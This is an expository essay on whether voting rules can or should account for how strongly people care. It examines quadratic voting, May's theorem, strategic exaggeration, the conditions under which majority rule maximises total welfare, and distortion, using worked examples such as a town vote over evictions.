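Under quadratic voting, a voter pays v squared in money or credits to cast v votes on a question, and the option with more votes wins. One vote costs 1 dollar, two cost 4 and three cost 9, so each extra vote costs more than the one before.

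The squared price is meant to make people buy votes in proportion to what they would pay for the outcome. Suppose a voter would pay w dollars to get her way and thinks that each vote she buys raises her side's chance of winning by q. Then v votes are worth wqv to her and cost v². She gains the most by buying wq/2 votes, so a person who would pay three times as much for the outcome buys three times as many votes, as long as everyone has the same estimate of q.

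In Laurence and Sher's example, Ann and Bob would each pay 1 dollar to stop a proposal, and Carol would pay 3 dollars to have it. Majority rule rejects the proposal by two votes to one. Under quadratic voting, Carol buys three times as many votes as either Ann or Bob, so she outvotes them by 3 to 2.

There are two ways to argue that Carol should win. One is that she could pay Ann and Bob 4/3 of a dollar each, which would leave each of the three a third of a dollar better off. But the election doesn't make her pay them, and Laurence and Sher think we should judge a decision by what will happen, including any payments that are likely to be made. The other argument is that 3 is more than 1 + 1, so total welfare is higher if she wins. This works only if a dollar matters equally to all three. Suppose Carol is rich, and a dollar means a fifth as much to her as it does to Ann or Bob. On a scale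 where a dollar to Ann counts as 1, Carol's 3 dollars count as a gain of 0.6, while Ann and Bob lose 2 between them.

Laurence and Sher make the general point that willingness to pay is the strength of a preference divided by how much a dollar matters to the person, so it overstates the preferences of the rich. This need not affect the result if rich and poor people have the same spread of opinions on an issue, but it can when they are on opposite sides. In that case, neither majority rule nor quadratic voting is always better for total welfare. Suppose a fifth of citizens are rich, a dollar again matters a fifth as much to them, and each would lose 1 unit of welfare from a policy that benefits everyone else. If each poor citizen gains less than 0.25, the policy lowers total welfare, but majority rule adopts it anyway. If each gains between 0.25 and 1.25, the policy raises total welfare,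 but quadratic voting rejects it. If each gains more than 1.25, both rules adopt it.

The criticism assumes that a dollar matters less to the rich, which is an interpersonal comparison that Robbins said nobody could prove. Laurence and Sher accept that this comparison is largely an ethical judgement. But adding up dollars also requires such a judgement, since it treats a dollar as equally important to everyone. Laurence and Sher consider charging richer voters more per vote, which would correct the bias in their model, but they are wary of making a country's basic voting rules depend on a disputable estimate of what money is worth to people.

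They also worry about legitimacy, apart from any effect on total welfare, because they think citizens should have an equal opportunity to influence major public decisions. If Ann and Carol were equally rich, Ann would have no complaint about Carol's extra votes, because she could have bought the same number at the same sacrifice. But if Ann is too poor to vote at all, she is hardly better off than someone the law bars from voting.

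Economists run into the same bias when they judge policies by people's average willingness to pay. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, cite work showing that such averages favour people with high incomes, and they propose looking at the median as well. Like majority rule, the median avoids comparing people's intensities by ignoring how much the losers lose. In the town, the median resident is one of the 60 who gain, so the measure passes the median test whether the other 40 lose 3 each or 300.

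### Giving everyone the same range

Another way to remove the advantage of the rich is to give everyone an equal budget. Laurence and Sher think quadratic voting is more promising with artificial credits that each voter spreads over several issues. Economists do something similar in relative utilitarianism, where they scale each person's utilities so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1, then add them up.

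Karni and Weymark derive the method from Harsanyi's theorem by adding a principle of impartiality. If two people disagree about two options, their preferences are equally strong on the 0 to 1 scale, and nobody else cares, then society should be indifferent between the options. This forces all the weights to be equal. The method also stops anyone from dominating the total by claiming stronger feelings, because even if Robbins's imagined visitor insisted that his caste felt everything ten times as deeply, his scale would still run from 0 to 1.

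The comparison is possible only because the method assumes that everyone has the same total stakes, meaning the same distance from their worst option to their best. Yet a tenant may lose her home under the worst option on the council's list, while a comfortable commuter's worst option may be a slightly longer drive. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that the method treats people as having the same capacity for well-being "even if they do not". This assumption rules out the caste member's boast, but also the tenant's legitimate claim to have more at stake.

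The effect is most obvious when there are only two options. Each resident's preferred option scores 1 and the other scores 0, so the town's totals are 60 and 40. Relative utilitarianism then gives the same answer as majority rule, because it assumes that all the residents' preferences are equally strong. The method can register intensity only when the scale covers more than the two options in dispute, so that a resident can have a small gap between the scores for those two and a large gap between others.

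Gerasimou's own proposal requires less information from people. They rank improvements without putting numbers on them, by answering questions such as whether they prefer a to b more than they prefer c to d. In his example, two football fans both want the same World Cup ticket most. One would pay $2,000 for it, $1,500 for the second-best match and $800 for the third. The other would pay $100, $40 and $20. Adding up dollars gives the best ticket to the first fan, but Gerasimou's method gives it to the second, because the step from second-best to best is the larger of the second fan's two steps and the smaller of the first fan's. This prevents the richer fan's bigger numbers from deciding the result, but it still assumes that a step's place in one person's list can be compared with its place in another's. The method also can't help with a yes-or-no vote, since each voter has only one step to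 rank.

### What rough comparisons can settle

None of these methods puts strength of preference on a precise common scale, but some judgements don't need one. Suppose the measure would take away the home of each of the 40 opponents and spare each of the 60 supporters a minor inconvenience. It does more harm than good in total if losing a home is more than one and a half times as bad as the inconvenience. Any reasonable comparison puts the ratio above that, so we don't have to know whether losing a home is a hundred times as bad or ten thousand.

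Such judgements draw on what happens to people as well as on how strongly they say they feel. This matters because people may not benefit from getting what they badly want. The economist A. C. Pigou (1951) pointed out in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* that people can desire things in the hope of satisfactions that never come. Someone who knows what eviction does to a family has evidence that a rating, a gamble or a bid would not provide.

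Harsanyi thought people often make comparisons like these in ordinary life. In a passage that Gerasimou quotes, he imagines having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wondering which of his friends would enjoy it most. He might get it wrong, but the question makes sense, and knowing his friends would help him answer it.

Rough comparisons fail when the numbers are very uneven or the losses are similar. If one family would lose its home so that 10,000 people could avoid a minor inconvenience, the total depends on whether losing the home is more than 10,000 times as bad as the inconvenience, and few people could say. If the 40 opponents would be somewhat more annoyed than the 60 supporters would be pleased, nobody can tell whether "somewhat" means more or less than one and a half times. Voting rules face a further difficulty because they can use only what voters put on their ballots, whereas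 a council that knows about the evictions can take them into account.

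## What does May's theorem say about intensity?

Kenneth May (1952) proved the best-known theorem in favour of majority rule in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*. It shows that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions, most of which sound like ordinary fairness. But the theorem assumes ballots that carry very little information. May had left intensity out before he imposed any of the conditions, so his result does not show that a fair vote must ignore how much people care.

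### The theorem and its proof

In the town's vote, +1 stands for a resident who prefers having the measure, −1 for one who prefers not having it, and 0 for one who is indifferent. A voting rule, in May's sense, takes a list of these numbers and returns +1 if the measure wins, −1 if it loses, and 0 for a tie. Majority rule returns whichever of +1 and −1 appears more often, or 0 if they appear equally often.

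A rule is decisive if it returns exactly one result for every possible list, with a tie counting as a result. It is anonymous if the result stays the same when residents swap votes, so only the number of votes of each kind matters. It is neutral if reversing every vote reverses the result, so a tie stays a tie. It is positively responsive if an option that is winning or tied wins outright after one resident shifts their vote towards it and nobody else changes theirs.

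Hansen (2009) gives four rules that each break a different one of May's four conditions and keep the other three, so none of the conditions is redundant.

| Rule | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| Majority rule, but both results hold at once in a tie | Decisive |
| Majority rule, but one named person's vote counts twice | Anonymous |
| The measure needs a two-thirds majority | Neutral |
| An option wins only if everyone votes for it, and otherwise there is a tie | Positively responsive |

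The proof can be illustrated with five voters, two in favour, two against and one indifferent. If a rule returned +1, neutrality would require it to return −1 when every vote is reversed. But the reversed list still has two in favour, two against and one indifferent, so anonymity requires the result to stay at +1. A decisive rule can't return both. The same reasoning excludes −1, so the result must be 0, as for any list with equal numbers on each side.

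If one supporter in a vote of three to two in favour became indifferent, the vote would be tied at two all, and the result would be 0. Moving her back to +1 makes the result +1, by positive responsiveness. For a vote of four to one, we can make three supporters indifferent and then move them back one at a time. The first move breaks the tie, and the other two preserve the win. The same method works for every list with more supporters than opponents. Each list with more opponents is the reverse of one on which the measure wins, so neutrality makes its result −1. The rule therefore agrees with majority rule on all 243 lists that five voters can produce.

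### Where intensity drops out

*Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026), a paper on voting rules and military deterrence, cites May for the claim that majority rule is "the only fair voting scheme". If that were right, any rule that counted intensity would be unfair to some voter or option.

We can check this with a rule that does count intensity. Residents write any number, positive or negative, on their ballots, and the measure wins if the total is above zero. We assume that the numbers are honest and that a unit means the same for everyone, which is a lot to assume. If two residents swap ballots, the total stays the same, so the rule is anonymous. If everyone reverses the sign of their number, the total changes sign, so the rule is neutral. It is decisive because every total is above, below or equal to zero. It is also positively responsive, because any resident who raises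 her number turns a total of zero into a positive one.

So adding up utilities is one of several rules that meet all four conditions. Majority rule fails positive responsiveness on these ballots. Suppose the town splits 50 to 50 and one supporter's gain rises from 1 to 2. She has moved towards the measure, but majority rule still returns a tie.

May's theorem excludes intensity by limiting ballots to +1, 0 and −1, before any of its four conditions apply. Suppose three voters' gains from a measure are +1, +1 and −3, for a total of −1, and another three voters' gains are +3, +3 and −1, for a total of +5. Both groups cast the same ballots, +1, +1 and −1, and no rule can return different results for identical ballots. Any rule that picks a winner here will therefore pick the option with lower total welfare in one of the two groups, whether or not it meets the four conditions.

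In *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule*, Goodin and List (2006) extend May's conditions to votes on any number of options. If each voter names a single option, plurality rule is the only rule that meets the conditions. If voters can approve of as many options as they like, the same conditions, with a slightly stronger form of anonymity, lead to approval voting, under which the option with the most approvals wins.

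Goodin and List don't defend the single-vote ballot itself. They discuss an example by Peter Fishburn in which 34 voters rank three options x, y, z, another 33 rank them y, z, x, and another 33 rank them z, y, x. Plurality rule selects x, although 66 of the 100 voters put it last. Goodin and List reply that the problem is using a ballot that doesn't record second and third choices. The town's 40 opponents could make the same complaint about a ballot that doesn't record the size of their losses.

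### Known stakes

Once ballots show only which option people prefer, anonymity and neutrality limit what a town can do for an intense minority. Suppose the council knows, without asking anyone, that the measure would evict the 40 opponents. It could give each of them two votes, and they would win by 80 to 60. Anonymity rules this out because the result would then depend on who cast which vote.

This restriction can reduce total welfare. In *The Price of “One Person, One Vote”*, Azrieli (2018) measures the fraction of expected total welfare that a group loses by using the best anonymous rule instead of the best rule of any kind. He notes that someone who wanted to maximise total welfare would typically give up anonymity when stakes differ. In *Pareto Efficiency and Weighted Majority Rules*, Azrieli and Kim (2014) show that if voters' preferences are independent and nobody can make payments,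 the best rule that gives people no reason to lie is a weighted majority. Each person's weight depends on how much she can be expected to gain if her favourite option wins. The weights reflect expected stakes, not actual intensity, so a tenant with double weight keeps it even if she turns out to care very little.

The council could instead adopt a rule that favours the minority's option, for example by requiring a two-thirds majority to pass the measure. The 60 supporters would then lose to the 40 opponents. This violates neutrality, but May noted that a society might give up neutrality to entrench constitutional rights, as Saunders (2010) reports in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* argues that breaking neutrality shows only that a rule privileges one option and that the privilege needs to be justified. That seems right, and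 it applies equally to breaking anonymity.

### Why voters would exaggerate

Voters can gain by misreporting the intensity of their preferences if it affects the result. This is a good reason to keep intensity off the ballot, though it isn't part of May's theorem. Suppose Maya votes between two options under any rule that accepts reports of intensity, and everyone else's reports stay fixed. If she could change the result in her favour by reporting 10 instead of 1, she would have a reason to report 10 when her true intensity was 1. If that switch changed the result against her, she would have a reason to report 1 when her true intensity was 10. Honesty can therefore be best for every voter in every situation only if the result ignores intensity.

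Economists call such rules strategy-proof. The argument works only if there are two options and no payments, and it limits each voter's input to May's +1, 0 or −1. Majority rule is then the only rule that meets his four conditions.

Suppose the town adds up voters' reports, each between −10 and +10. Honest reports give a total of −60, and the measure fails. But if the 60 supporters all write 10 instead of 1, the total becomes 600 − 120 = 480. If the 40 opponents respond by writing −10, the total falls to 200 and the measure still passes, as it would under a simple majority vote. Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023) prove the general version in *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility*. With two options, and no voter holding more than half of the total weight, reporting the most extreme number never hurts a voter and sometimes helps.

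Their main theorem covers any number of options. They call a rule efficient if no other rule would raise someone's expected payoff without lowering anyone else's. Every efficient rule maximises some weighted sum of payoffs. Unless one person has all the weight, at least one voter with no more than half the weight can gain by exaggerating. So the only efficient rule that gives nobody a reason to lie is dictatorship, where the dictator always gets her favourite option. Majority rule gives people no reason to lie about which side they are on, but it sacrifices some efficiency.

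Groups face the same temptation. *The Winner-Take-All Dilemma* (2022), by the same two economists, considers states or parties that can divide their voting weight to reflect their members' divided opinions. Each group does best by putting all its weight behind the side that most of its members prefer, even though the groups could do better by agreeing not to.

Payments change the argument, because a voter with an intensity of 1 won't claim 10 if doing so costs more than the result is worth to her. Quadratic voting relies on this. *Efficient Voting with Penalties* considers the general case of rules that can penalize voters, and concludes that an efficient one is always a weighted majority rule.

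In *Ordinal versus Cardinal Voting Rules*, Kim (2013) shows that with three or more options, a rule that uses intensity can produce more total welfare than any rule based on rankings alone, without giving voters a reason to lie. One intuition for this is that a third option can make exaggeration backfire. A voter who overstates the gap between her first and second choices may help her third choice to win.

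### An exception with three voters

Strategy-proofness requires that honesty be each voter's best choice whatever the others report. A weaker requirement is that honesty be best on average, given what each voter believes about the others. Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025) found in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society* that rules meeting this weaker requirement can take some account of intensity, even with two options and no payments.

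One example is a homeowners' association that votes on projects such as renovating the pool, which some members usually care about much more than others. Under the weaker requirement, a member who favours a project still can't raise its average chance of passing by claiming to care more. But intensity can affect the result in particular cases, as long as the effects cancel out on average. This sometimes helps, but only if there are at least three members and they don't all have the same odds of each gain or loss.

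In their example, two members have high stakes in a project: each is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 100. The third is equally likely to gain 1 or lose 1. Everyone knows these odds, but each knows only their own actual value. If the association just counts votes, its best rule is unanimity, because when exactly two members are in favour, there is a two in three chance that the lone opponent is a high-stakes member who would lose 100. All three are in favour one time in eight, for a total gain of 21, so unanimity produces an average total gain of 21/8, or about 2.6.

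Azrieli and his co-authors found a rule that does better by using the reported numbers, without regard to who reported which.

| Reports | Chance if everyone is honest | Unanimity | Their rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positive | 1/8 | Passes | Passes |
| 10, 10, −1 | 1/8 | Fails | Passes |
| 1, 1, −100 | 0 | Fails | Passes |
| −100, −100, −100 | 0 | Fails | Passes |
| Anything else | 6/8 | Fails | Fails |

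The improvement comes entirely from the case of 10, 10 and −1, where the project produces a total gain of 19. This raises the average by 19/8, to 5.

It looks absurd for a project to pass because all three members report the strongest possible opposition, but this provision keeps the low-stakes member honest. Suppose she would lose 1. Without the provision, she could report −100 and block the project whenever the other two wanted it. With it, the same lie would also push the project through whenever the other two opposed it, which is equally likely. Whatever she reports, the project has a one in four chance of passing. A high-stakes member, by contrast, raises its chance from zero to one half by reporting that he is in favour. The provision for 1, 1 and −100 removes a similar temptation. Without it, a high-stakes member who unexpectedly stood to gain only 1 would have a reason to claim 10.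 (The full proof gives each member a tiny chance of having such an unexpected value.)

The reports mainly identify the two high-stakes members without naming them. If everyone is honest, the project passes exactly when both of those members want it. The rule is anonymous in May's sense, but it gives those two people all the influence.

It is also fragile, because the low-stakes member could block the project by reporting −100 if she found out that the other two were in favour. Azrieli and colleagues acknowledge that such rules depend delicately on everyone knowing the odds, and that a requirement of strategy-proofness would rule them out. A real association would struggle to use one, but the example shows that honest reports of intensity can be useful in a choice between two options.

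### What the theorem can justify

Goodin and List name many democratic theorists who rely on May's theorem, including Dahl, who made it the second of his four justifications for majority rule in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), more than thirty years after he raised the intensity problem. The theorem supports using majority rule if the town uses yes-or-no ballots, wants a definite result from every vote, wants each vote to be able to break a tie, and has no good reason to favour any resident or either option. Anyone who proposes a different rule for the same ballots has to say which condition they would give up.

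Saunders points out that this becomes a moral argument only if we have reasons to accept the conditions. He adds that May considered only rules that always return the same result for the same votes, which excludes lottery voting, where officials draw one ballot at random and let it decide. In the town, the 40 opponents would have a 40% chance of winning. Every ballot has the same chance of deciding the outcome, and an extra vote for either option improves that option's chances, so Saunders thinks lottery voting captures most of what makes May's conditions attractive. He sees a case for it where majority rule would permanently shut out a minority. But lottery voting also ignores intensity, because the opponents' chance is 40% whether they would lose their homes or a minute of their time.

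The exaggeration argument gives a practical reason not to ask people how much they care, but it doesn't show that the answer is morally irrelevant. It also doesn't apply to evidence other than voters' own reports, such as leases that show who would be evicted. If the council has seen the leases and still gives each tenant one vote and lets the 60 win, it needs a moral defence of anonymity and neutrality, which May's theorem doesn't provide.

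## When does majority rule give the greatest total welfare?

The council could defend itself by saying that majority rule usually produces the greatest total welfare. We can work out exactly when it does.

### The break-even share

Suppose a share m of residents would gain a each on average from a change, and everyone else would lose b each on average. Total welfare per resident then changes by ma − (1 − m)b. This is positive only when

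m > b/(a + b).

| Average loss | Share of residents who must gain |
|---|---|
| A third of the average gain | More than 25% |
| Equal to the average gain | More than 50% |
| Twice the average gain | More than 66.7% |
| Three times the average gain | More than 75% |

In the town, each opponent loses three times what each supporter gains, so the measure would need more than 75 supporters to raise total welfare, and it has only 60. With 76, total welfare would rise by 76 − 72 = 4. The formula uses averages, so the 40 opponents don't all have to lose the same amount. If 10 of them lost 9 each and the other 30 lost 1 each, the average loss would still be 3.

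In the park example, majority rule can make the opposite error and reject a project that would raise total welfare. If each user would gain three times as much as each other resident would lose, the park is worth building when more than a quarter of residents would use it, but majority rule requires more than half. Majority rule gives the wrong answer whenever the share of supporters lies between one half and the break-even share. A fixed two-thirds requirement can also give the wrong answer, because it matches the break-even share only when each loss is twice as large as each gain.

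Defenders of majority rule therefore need a reason to think that the two sides care roughly equally, or that any difference is too small to change which option gives the greater total welfare.

### The early utilitarians

According to *Majority Rule*, the followers of Jeremy Bentham, who judged governments by the happiness they produced, accepted equality without question and treated majority rule as a consequence of it. James Mill, Bentham's ally, argued in his *Essay on Government* (1820) that good government requires an "identity of interest" between the rulers and the ruled. In the version of this argument given in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The use of democracy*, people pursue their own interests, so if the people as a whole are in charge, they will promote the interests of the whole. The article adds that this assumes people know their interests, which they may not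 if they care too much about the near future.

The argument also holds only if the voters' stakes are roughly equal, and in the town they are not. The slogan "the greatest happiness of the greatest number" makes this easy to miss because it combines two goals that can conflict. The option that most people prefer may not produce the greatest total happiness.

Mill's argument is much stronger against the governments he wanted to reform. Suppose five residents run the town and can pass a measure that benefits them at the expense of the other 95. By the same formula, the measure raises total welfare only if each of the five gains more than 19 times what each of the others loses. Few privileges are worth that much to the people who hold them. So a utilitarian has good reason to prefer majority rule to rule by a small elite, even if majorities sometimes override a minority that cares more.

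Jonathan Riley's *Utilitarian Ethics and Democratic Government* (1990) cites commentaries on majority voting and utilitarianism from the early 1800s onward. Riley gave no formal proof, but his conclusions are close to those that Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor had already proved.

### The argument from ignorance

A more modest defence of majority rule is that a council often doesn't know which side cares more. Without evidence either way, it should expect people on both sides to care equally on average, so siding with the majority gives the greater expected total welfare.

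This doesn't require the council to believe that both sides care equally. Suppose a measure has 60 votes for and 40 against, and the council knows that one side has three units of welfare at stake per person and the other has one, but not which is which. If the minority has more at stake, passing the measure changes total welfare by −60. If the majority does, the change is +140. With even odds, the expected change is +40, so the council should pass the measure. It should reject the measure only if it is more than 70% sure that the minority has more at stake per person.

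The economist Abba Lerner had used similar reasoning in 1944 to defend an equal distribution of wealth. He argued that if an extra pound matters less to people as they get richer, and we are totally ignorant of how much satisfaction different people get from money, equal shares give the highest expected total satisfaction. Pivato (2013), in *Statistical utilitarianism*, observes that this argument works only if we translate "total ignorance" into quite specific assumptions about probabilities. The argument for majority rule also needs a specific assumption, that how much people care is unrelated to whether they are in the minority.

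That assumption is sometimes false. Suppose an incinerator will do a fixed amount of harm, and the council can either spread the harm across the town or concentrate it on one street. The fewer people who bear it, the more each of them loses, so their small number is a reason to suspect that they care intensely. The argument also doesn't apply to a council that has seen the tenants' leases, because that council is no longer ignorant.

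### Rae and Taylor's theorem

Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, imagined someone choosing a rule for a committee before knowing what it will vote on. The rule sets how many votes a proposal needs to pass, from one to the full membership. This person wants to minimize the combined chance that the committee will reject a proposal she supports or adopt one she opposes.

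Rae assumed that members vote independently and sincerely, and that each is equally likely to vote for or against a proposal. He also assumed that every defeat is equally bad, whatever the issue and whether it brings an unwanted change or keeps an unwanted status quo. Under these conditions, majority rule gives a member the best chance of getting her way. Taylor (1969) proved this in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*. In a committee of five, the chances are as follows.

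| Votes needed to pass a proposal | Chance that a member gets her way |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17/32 (53%) |
| 2 | 20/32 (63%) |
| 3 | 22/32 (69%) |
| 4 | 20/32 (63%) |
| 5 | 17/32 (53%) |

(In a committee with an even number of members, passing proposals on exactly half the votes does equally well.)

If a vote splits three to two, siding with the three satisfies more people than siding with the two. Majority rule always sides with the larger group, so no rule can satisfy more people in total, however they vote. The assumptions about independence and equal odds serve only to ensure that every member has the same chance of being satisfied.

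Getting one's way more often is the same as being better off only if every victory is worth the same. Rae knew this, but in a footnote citing Kendall and Carey he set aside the "problem of intensity" because he thought it theoretically intractable. His theorem assumes that the situation Dahl described never arises, so it cannot be used to answer Dahl's question.

Rae considered what he called positional preferences, where a member minds one kind of defeat more than the other. A conservative, for example, may find an unwanted change worse than a missed improvement. Suppose each of five members loses 3 from an unwanted change and gains 1 from a welcome one. A proposal that passes by three to two then lowers total welfare by 3, while one that passes by four to one raises it by 1, so the best rule requires four votes. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*,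 report that such asymmetries can make any threshold above one half the best one.

Marc Fleurbaey later extended the theorem to people with different stakes. Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025) explain in *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* that a weighted voting rule maximises the sum of people's chances of getting their way, with each person's chance given the same weight as their vote. If the weights are proportional to what each person has at stake, that sum is expected total welfare. Majority rule is the special case in which everyone has the same stake.

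Schmitz and Tröger's contribution was to let people be unsure how much they will care as well as which side they will take. They assumed that everyone has the same odds of any given gain or loss, and that neither option is favoured in advance. If people's gains and losses are also independent of one another, majority rule gives the greatest total welfare of all the rules that treat voters alike and give them no reason to lie. Under these assumptions, intensity still varies from person to person, but a small group is no more likely to feel strongly than a large one.

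Majority rule can lose this advantage when minorities tend to be more strongly affected. Suppose the town regularly splits 60 to 40, and each of the 40 always loses three times as much from defeat as each of the 60 would. Letting the smaller side win would maximise total welfare, but people would then have a reason to vote against what they wanted. Schmitz and Tröger show that in such cases it may be better to toss a coin unless one side has a large enough majority. This would cut the town's expected loss from 60 to 30. Before the votes begin, nobody knows which side they will be on, so everyone would prefer this rule.

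### The median and the mean

Majority rule adopts a measure when the median, or middle value, of residents' gains and losses is positive, while total welfare rises when the mean is positive. In the town, the median is +1 and the mean is −0.6.

Pivato (2014), in *Condorcet Meets Bentham*, calls a population concordant if majority rule chooses the option with the greatest total welfare. With two options, this means that the median and mean of voters' gains from choosing one option over the other have the same sign. This requirement is weaker than equal intensity, because the minority can care much more than the majority on average, as long as the difference isn't large enough to change the sign of the mean. If the gains are distributed symmetrically, the mean and median are equal, so their signs match.

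Pivato described concordance as "a mild assumption" because a large population will satisfy it with very high probability if certain plausible random processes generate people's preferences. His result also covers more than two options. Under concordance, some option beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, and that option gives the greatest total welfare.

A large population helps because chance differences in how strongly people feel tend to cancel out. One unusually angry resident in a village of nine can pull the mean below zero while the median stays positive. This is less likely in a city of a million, where both sides will probably include angry and indifferent people in about the proportions that the random process implies.

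But a larger population does not help when most people are likely to gain from a measure but its average effect is a loss. Suppose each person independently has a 60% chance of gaining 1 and a 40% chance of losing 3. In a group of nine, eight might happen to gain, and the measure would then do more good than harm. In a city of a million, the share who gain will almost certainly be very close to 60%, well below the 75% at which total gains equal total losses. As the population grows, the majority therefore becomes more likely to choose the option that lowers total welfare.

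So whether the assumption is mild depends on the issue. It seems reasonable for a vote on the colour of the buses, where strong feelings are as likely on one side as on the other. It is much less reasonable for evictions, incinerators or a road through someone's farm, where many people benefit slightly and a few are badly harmed.

### Manski's cautious rule

In *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, Manski (2024) asks what a planner can learn from a vote without assuming anything about how preferences are distributed. He measures everyone's welfare on a common scale from 0 to 1, and supposes that the planner knows people's current welfare but not what it would be under a proposed change. Everyone must vote, which rules out the possibility, suggested by the constitutional scholar John Hart Ely, that people who care little will stay home.

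Suppose everyone's welfare is now 0.7, and 60% vote for the change. Each supporter must expect to end up between 0.7 and 1, and each opponent between 0 and 0.7. Average welfare after the change could be as low as 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, or as high as 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88. The current 0.7 lies inside this range. Manski proves that current average welfare always lies inside the range, so we can never tell from the vote alone which policy is better.

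If the planner looks only at the worst case, she will keep the status quo every time, even after a vote of 99% for change, because the change could still turn out worse. A less extreme rule is minimax regret, under which she compares how much welfare she could lose by each choice and picks the one with the smaller maximum loss. Keeping the status quo could lose at most 0.88 − 0.7 = 0.18, and adopting the change could lose at most 0.7 − 0.42 = 0.28. By this rule she should keep the status quo, although 60% voted against it.

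Manski shows that this approach always means adopting the change when its share of the vote is higher than the average welfare of the status quo. With welfare at 0.7, the change needs more than 70% of the vote, and with welfare at 0.3, it needs more than 30%. The threshold rises with welfare because people who are better off have more to lose from a change and less to gain. When everyone starts at 0.7, a supporter can gain at most 0.3 and an opponent can lose at most 0.7, so the break-even share is 0.7/(0.3 + 0.7) = 0.7.

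Manski knows of no existing voting procedure that works like this, and thinks the idea deserves serious consideration. But the threshold depends on where the scale starts and stops. If we extend the bottom of the scale from 0 to −1, to allow for a worse outcome than anyone had considered, and then convert it back to a 0 to 1 scale, the same status quo moves from 0.7 to 0.85 and the change now needs more than 85% of the vote. The rule also treats the worst and best outcomes on the scale as possible results of every proposal, even a new bus timetable, which is likely to make people slightly late at most. Anyone who doubts that we can compare people's welfare at all will also question how the status quo was given a value of 0.7.

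His more basic point holds despite these objections. Anyone who infers from a 60% vote that a policy is better for people overall is also assuming something about how strongly each side feels. Pivato gives reasons for making such an assumption about some populations, but they come from his models of how preferences arise, and we cannot confirm them from the ballots.

### Winning some and losing some

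Another defence is that we should judge majority rule over many votes, because everyone wins some and loses some, and the differences even out. Suppose the town holds 100 votes that all split 60 to 40. Every time, each winner gains 1 and each loser loses either 1 or 3. The minority may change from vote to vote so that everyone loses equally often, or it may always be the same 40 people.

| Minority | Loss per defeat | Result for each resident | Total welfare |
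|---|---|---|---|
| Changes every time | 1 | +20 for everyone | +2,000 |
| Always the same 40 | 1 | +100 for the 60, −100 for the 40 | +2,000 |
| Changes every time | 3 | −60 for everyone | −6,000 |
| Always the same 40 | 3 | +100 for the 60, −300 for the 40 | −6,000 |

The defence works in the first row. In the third row, everyone wins 60 votes out of 100 but still ends up worse off than if the town had rejected every measure. Taking turns in the intense minority shares the losses fairly but doesn't reduce their total.

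The averages look better if the majority sometimes cares more. If minority members each have three times as much at stake in half of the votes and majority members do in the other half, total welfare rises by 4,000 units over the 100 votes. Each person gains 40 units on average if the minority changes from vote to vote. But if the same 40 people lose every time, each of them loses 200 units while each of the others gains 200.

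Even so, the totals in the first two rows are identical. Someone who cares only about total welfare has no reason to prefer a town where defeats are shared to one where the same people always lose. The permanent minority's complaint in the second row is about fairness, and it would still apply if everyone cared equally.

Nitzan and Nitzan quote an earlier paper by Eyal Baharad and Shmuel Nitzan that separates the two problems. Some people lose whenever a majority can decide an issue alone, but this is less threatening if no fixed group holds the power. A permanent minority is more likely to become deeply alienated from the political system.

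The theorems about getting one's way also offer little protection. Nakada and colleagues propose, as a minimum standard, that under any pattern of preferences at least one person should get her way more than half the time. With an odd number of voters, majority rule always meets this standard. But it would meet it even in a town where the same 60 people won every vote and the other 41 lost every one. The average success rate would be about 59%, but no individual's rate would be close to that.

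Rae pointed out that one faction can exploit another under other rules besides majority rule. If the town required 70 votes to change anything, the 40 could keep every law that harmed the 60. He also considered letting a minority govern itself separately, and mentioned proposals of this kind for French Quebec and Black America. But he thought a separate community would have far fewer resources, so it might have to abandon policies that the undivided community could afford.

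### Distortion and known stakes

Computer scientists quantify how bad the result of a vote can be with a voting rule's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio between the highest achievable total welfare and the total welfare of the option the rule selects. This definition assumes that nobody's welfare is negative under any option. In the town, suppose passing the measure gives each supporter a welfare of 1 and each opponent 0, while rejecting it gives each supporter 0 and each opponent 3. Passing it gives a total of 60 and rejecting it would give 120, so the ratio in this case is 2.

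Total welfare can be much higher under the option the majority rejects. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, use a dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over whether to allow taller buildings to make room for more affordable housing. They imagine a referendum in which 10% of residents are renters at risk of losing their homes, and 90% are homeowners worried about property values. Accepting the proposal is worth 100 to each renter, and rejecting it is worth 1 to each homeowner. Nine in ten vote to reject it. For every 100 residents, rejecting the proposal gives a total welfare of 90, while accepting it would have given 1,000.

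Raising the renters' 100 to 1,000, 10,000 or more would make the ratio as large as we like without changing any votes. Distortion is therefore unbounded, as it is for every rule that uses only rankings and doesn't involve chance. Distortion measures the worst case, so this result is compatible with Pivato's view that such cases are rare in large populations.

A voting rule can do better if it also has one number for each voter showing how much she has at stake, such as the gap between her best and worst options. With two options, weighting votes by that gap always selects the one with greater total welfare. With more than two, the best available method is to weight each voter's first choice by her stakes and pick the option with the highest total. Its distortion is at most the number of options, so with five options the winner provides at least a fifth of the greatest possible welfare.

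Knowing people's stakes doesn't entirely remove the problem, because they may value the options between their best and worst differently. Suppose half the town wants a school in the east, half wants it in the west, everyone's second choice is the centre, and everyone has equal stakes. If people like the centre almost as much as their first choice, it gives nearly twice the total welfare of either other site. If it is as useless to them as their last choice, it gives none. The rankings and stakes are the same in both cases, so a rule based on them can avoid the risk of total failure only by choosing east or west, which may give only about half the welfare the centre would have given.

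Taking stakes into account also improves most other voting methods surprisingly little. Many of them, including the Borda count, can select an option that nobody ranks first, and Flanigan and colleagues show that such methods still have unbounded distortion. They caution that this is again only a worst-case result.

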